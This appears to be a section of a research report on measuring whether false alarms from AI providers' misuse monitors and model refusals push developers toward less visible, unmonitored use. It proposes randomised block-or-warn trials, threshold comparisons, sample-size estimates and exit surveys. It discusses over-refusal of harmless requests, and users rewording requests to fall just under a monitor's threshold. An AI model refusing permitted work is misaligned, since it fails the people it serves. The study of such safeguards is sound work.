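### Refusals that happen by chance

The closest existing study is probably Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which measured whether people stop chatting after a model refuses them. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes answers a prompt and sometimes refuses it. Among people who sent nearly identical prompts, luck therefore largely determined who was refused.

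Kireyev applied this idea to public logs of 15 models and checked whether each user wrote again after the model's first reply. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

Among users of the open-weight model Koala-13B, those who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model does. A provider that compared blocked developers with everyone else could likewise overestimate the effect of its blocks.

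Continuing after a refusal isn't always a good sign either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request.

The study can't show whether false alarms make developers less transparent. It follows people for only one turn of one conversation, it covers the model's refusals, not a monitor's blocks, and some of the requests presumably deserved a refusal. A provider could extend the method by following accounts for months. This would work best for a monitor that reads the model's answers, since the same prompt might trigger it on one try and not the next, while a monitor that reads only the prompt will usually give the same result each time.

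A service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, could also try this if it keeps the necessary logs. It might see a user switch to an open-weight model after a refusal, but it wouldn't see a switch to a model running on the user's own computer.

### Blocking some requests at random

If the monitor's decisions involve no randomness, the provider can run an experiment by randomly choosing which requests to flag. It would choose only from requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless.

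1. The provider picks a range of monitor scores within the margin. It leaves out subjects in which one mistake could be catastrophic, such as virology.
2. When an account first sends a request in that range, the provider assigns the account at random to be blocked or only warned, and keeps it in that group for 90 days. A warned developer sees that her request set off an alarm but still gets the answer.
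3. Reviewers who don't know which group the account is in judge whether that first request was harmless. The main comparison includes only the accounts whose request was.
4. The provider follows all of these accounts for six months, including any that fall silent, and compares how many in each group reduced their visibility.

Researchers could tell two groups of developers that a monitor has flagged them, but stop the work of only one group. The difference in transparency between the groups would measure the effect of being wrongly stopped, separately from the effect of being watched. To measure the effect of the warning alone, they could compare the group that was warned but not stopped with a third group that received the AI's answer without a warning.

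The notices need similar wording, because wording strongly affects how people react. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study with 480 participants, found that giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. It measured what participants thought of the answers, not what they did next.

Random assignment controls for prices, rival models and duties to clients, because these should affect both groups equally on average. It doesn't stop the groups from influencing each other. An engineer who gets only warnings may hear from a blocked colleague and move her work too, which would make the effect look smaller. The provider can prevent most of this influence by assigning whole organisations instead of single accounts.

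Payment companies already run experiments of this kind. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payment company Stripe can let through a small random share of the payments its fraud detector would have blocked. It lets through more payments near the threshold and almost none with the highest fraud scores. Stripe does this to learn how often its detector is right, and an AI provider would learn the same from the warned group.

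The experiment blocks nobody who wouldn't have been blocked anyway, so the added risk comes from the requests that the provider lets through. This risk is the main ethical difficulty because a provider can't put a reliable price on an exploit, whereas Stripe can limit its losses by setting a budget for fraud. Attackers might also open many accounts in the hope that one is assigned to the warned group. Using only established accounts would make that harder, and a second check could stop clearly dangerous requests in both groups.

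Consent is also difficult, because if the provider explains the experiment to each developer, a blocked developer will know that she was chosen at random and may not react as she normally would. A general notice that the provider tests its safeguards would tell developers less but wouldn't spoil the result. The reviewers also have to read people's requests, so customers with zero data retention can't take part unless they agree to share theirs. The experiment would then provide little evidence about the developers who had already chosen to be less visible.

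### Comparing accounts around the threshold

A provider that won't let anything extra through can use a regression discontinuity design instead. This design needs a score, a cutoff and a treatment that depends on which side of the cutoff the score falls (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*). A misuse monitor that blocks requests above a fixed score has all three. If it blocks at 0.80, a request that scores 0.79 and one that scores 0.81 are probably much alike, but only the developer who sent the second one gets a block.

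The provider would take each account's first request that scored close to the monitor's threshold and have reviewers judge whether it was harmless, without seeing the score. It would keep only the harmless requests and compare what the accounts above and below the threshold did afterwards.

In practice, a second check may release some requests above the threshold, and another safeguard may block some below it. Researchers call this a fuzzy design, and they correct for it by dividing one jump by the other:

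$$\text{effect of a block} = \frac{\text{jump in accounts that reduce visibility}}{\text{jump in accounts that get blocked}}.$$

Suppose 4.2% of accounts just below the threshold later reduce their visibility, compared with 5.6% just above it, and the share blocked rises from 10% to 80% at the threshold. The effect of a block is then the 1.4-point difference divided by 0.7, or 2 percentage points.

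The method fails if developers can control which side of the threshold their requests fall on. Someone who rewords a request until it gets through will end up just below the threshold, and is not a typical user. Using only each developer's first request helps, and an unusually large number of requests just below the threshold would be a warning sign. The method also requires that nothing else changes at the threshold. If an alarm also leads to human review or longer storage, the comparison measures the combined effect of the alarm and these other changes.

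*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) reports a study like this, using 412 million Facebook comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher threshold it deleted them and warned the user. Among people who hadn't recently broken the rules, those just below the deletion threshold made about 13 comments in the next week. Deletion lowered that by about 4.6. Over four weeks the estimated loss was 2 comments, and could easily have been zero. A provider that followed its developers for just a week might therefore mistake a temporary drop in activity for a lasting one.

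After a deletion, users also had fewer of their later comments hidden or deleted, and this effect lasted. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interpret this decline as better behaviour. Among honest developers, a similar fall in alarms could mean they had learned to avoid suspicious words.

Because the method compares only borderline cases, it can't show what happens to a biologist whose every request scores far above the threshold. It also measures the effect of only one block, while the developers who complain most have had many. The random experiment can cover repeated blocks because each account stays in its group for 90 days.

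Only a provider can run either study in full, because outsiders don't have the scores, the thresholds or the account histories. The provider could make an embarrassing result harder to hide by publishing the study plan beforehand and letting outside researchers analyse the data.

### How many accounts it would take

Suppose that 4% of warned accounts reduce their visibility within six months, and the provider wants to detect a rise to 6% among blocked ones. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula that Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives for comparing two proportions then yields

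$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.06 \times 0.94}{(0.06 - 0.04)^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

accounts in each group. About 74 warned accounts and 112 blocked ones would reduce their visibility, so the whole finding would rest on a difference of fewer than 40 accounts. A few dozen mistakes in classifying them could hide the effect.

If reviewers find only 80% of the first requests harmless, the provider has to start with about 2,325 accounts per group. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 6,740 harmless accounts per group. Gan recommends allowing for people who drop out, often 10% in clinical trials, but here the provider can't just discard developers who disappear, because their leaving may be the effect the study is meant to detect.

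Assigning whole organisations also raises the number, because colleagues tend to act alike. Counting one person's repeated requests as if they came from different people raises it too. In one of Kireyev's datasets, accounting for repeat users made the margin of error more than six times as wide.

The threshold comparison needs far more accounts than a randomised trial because it relies on those near the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) used data from four education studies and found that this kind of comparison took 9 to 17 times as many schools or students, which would mean roughly 17,000 to 32,000 accounts on each side. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* gives a lower multiple of three to four, or about 5,600 to 7,400 accounts.

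Researchers often fall short of such numbers. A rise from 4% to 6% is an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. Of 64 analyses examined in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021), only 17% had at least a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If a provider ran a small study of this kind and found no effect, that would be very weak evidence that false alarms are harmless.

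### What counts as reduced visibility

The provider has to decide in advance which changes to count. Four seem useful, but each can mislead.

| Change after the alarm | Why it might not mean hiding | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The account asks for zero data retention | A new client or a lawyer may require it | Individuals, who usually can't get it |
| Work on the flagged topic falls while other work continues | The project may have ended | Flagged work that continues in disguise |
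| The developer declares fewer tests | She may have less to test | Tests that she never declared |
| The developer says she moved to an unmonitored model | She may have moved to save money | People who don't want to say |

In the randomized experiment, most of the innocent explanations should be equally common in both groups, so they add noise without creating a false effect. For example, warned and blocked developers are equally likely to get a new client. The last column is a bigger problem, because blocked developers may be the ones who disguise their work or refuse to answer.

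The number of requests for zero retention also depends on what the provider offers at the time. A low number in July would have been weak evidence of low demand, because Anthropic wasn't yet offering zero retention for Fable.

Work on the flagged topic is probably the best measure available from a provider's own records, but it relies on software to recognise the topic. A developer who only stops writing the word "exploit" may seem to have given up security work. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) offers a possible parallel. After a correction, accounts that had often posted misleading claims, many of them political, posted more misleading claims about other subjects. They may have moved to topics that attract fewer fact-checks.

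Declared tests are too rare to be the main measure, since few providers could find 1,860 testers for each group. The provider should choose one main measure beforehand, such as whether an account makes any of the four changes. If it instead tested all four measures separately and announced whichever gave a result, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, assuming independent tests at the 5% level.

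### Asking the people who left

When a developer stops using her account, the provider can't tell whether she moved to an unmonitored model, switched to a competitor with an equally strict monitor, or dropped the work, so someone has to ask her.

The survey should go to people in both the blocked and the warned groups who left the provider. Otherwise, departures caused by a cheaper rival will look like departures caused by blocks. Before it mentions false alarms, the survey should let people give several reasons for leaving and ask what they use now and who can see their use of it. An outside organisation should run the survey and keep individual answers from the provider, because a developer who left to avoid scrutiny is unlikely to tell the provider about her new arrangements.

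Many developers who leave after being blocked won't reply to a survey. Suppose 200 leave, 100 answer, and 40 of those say they moved to a model that nobody monitors. The true share of the 200 who moved to one could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 100 did, to 70%, if all of them did. Surveying more people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range, so the researchers should spend their money on persuading the other 100 to answer.
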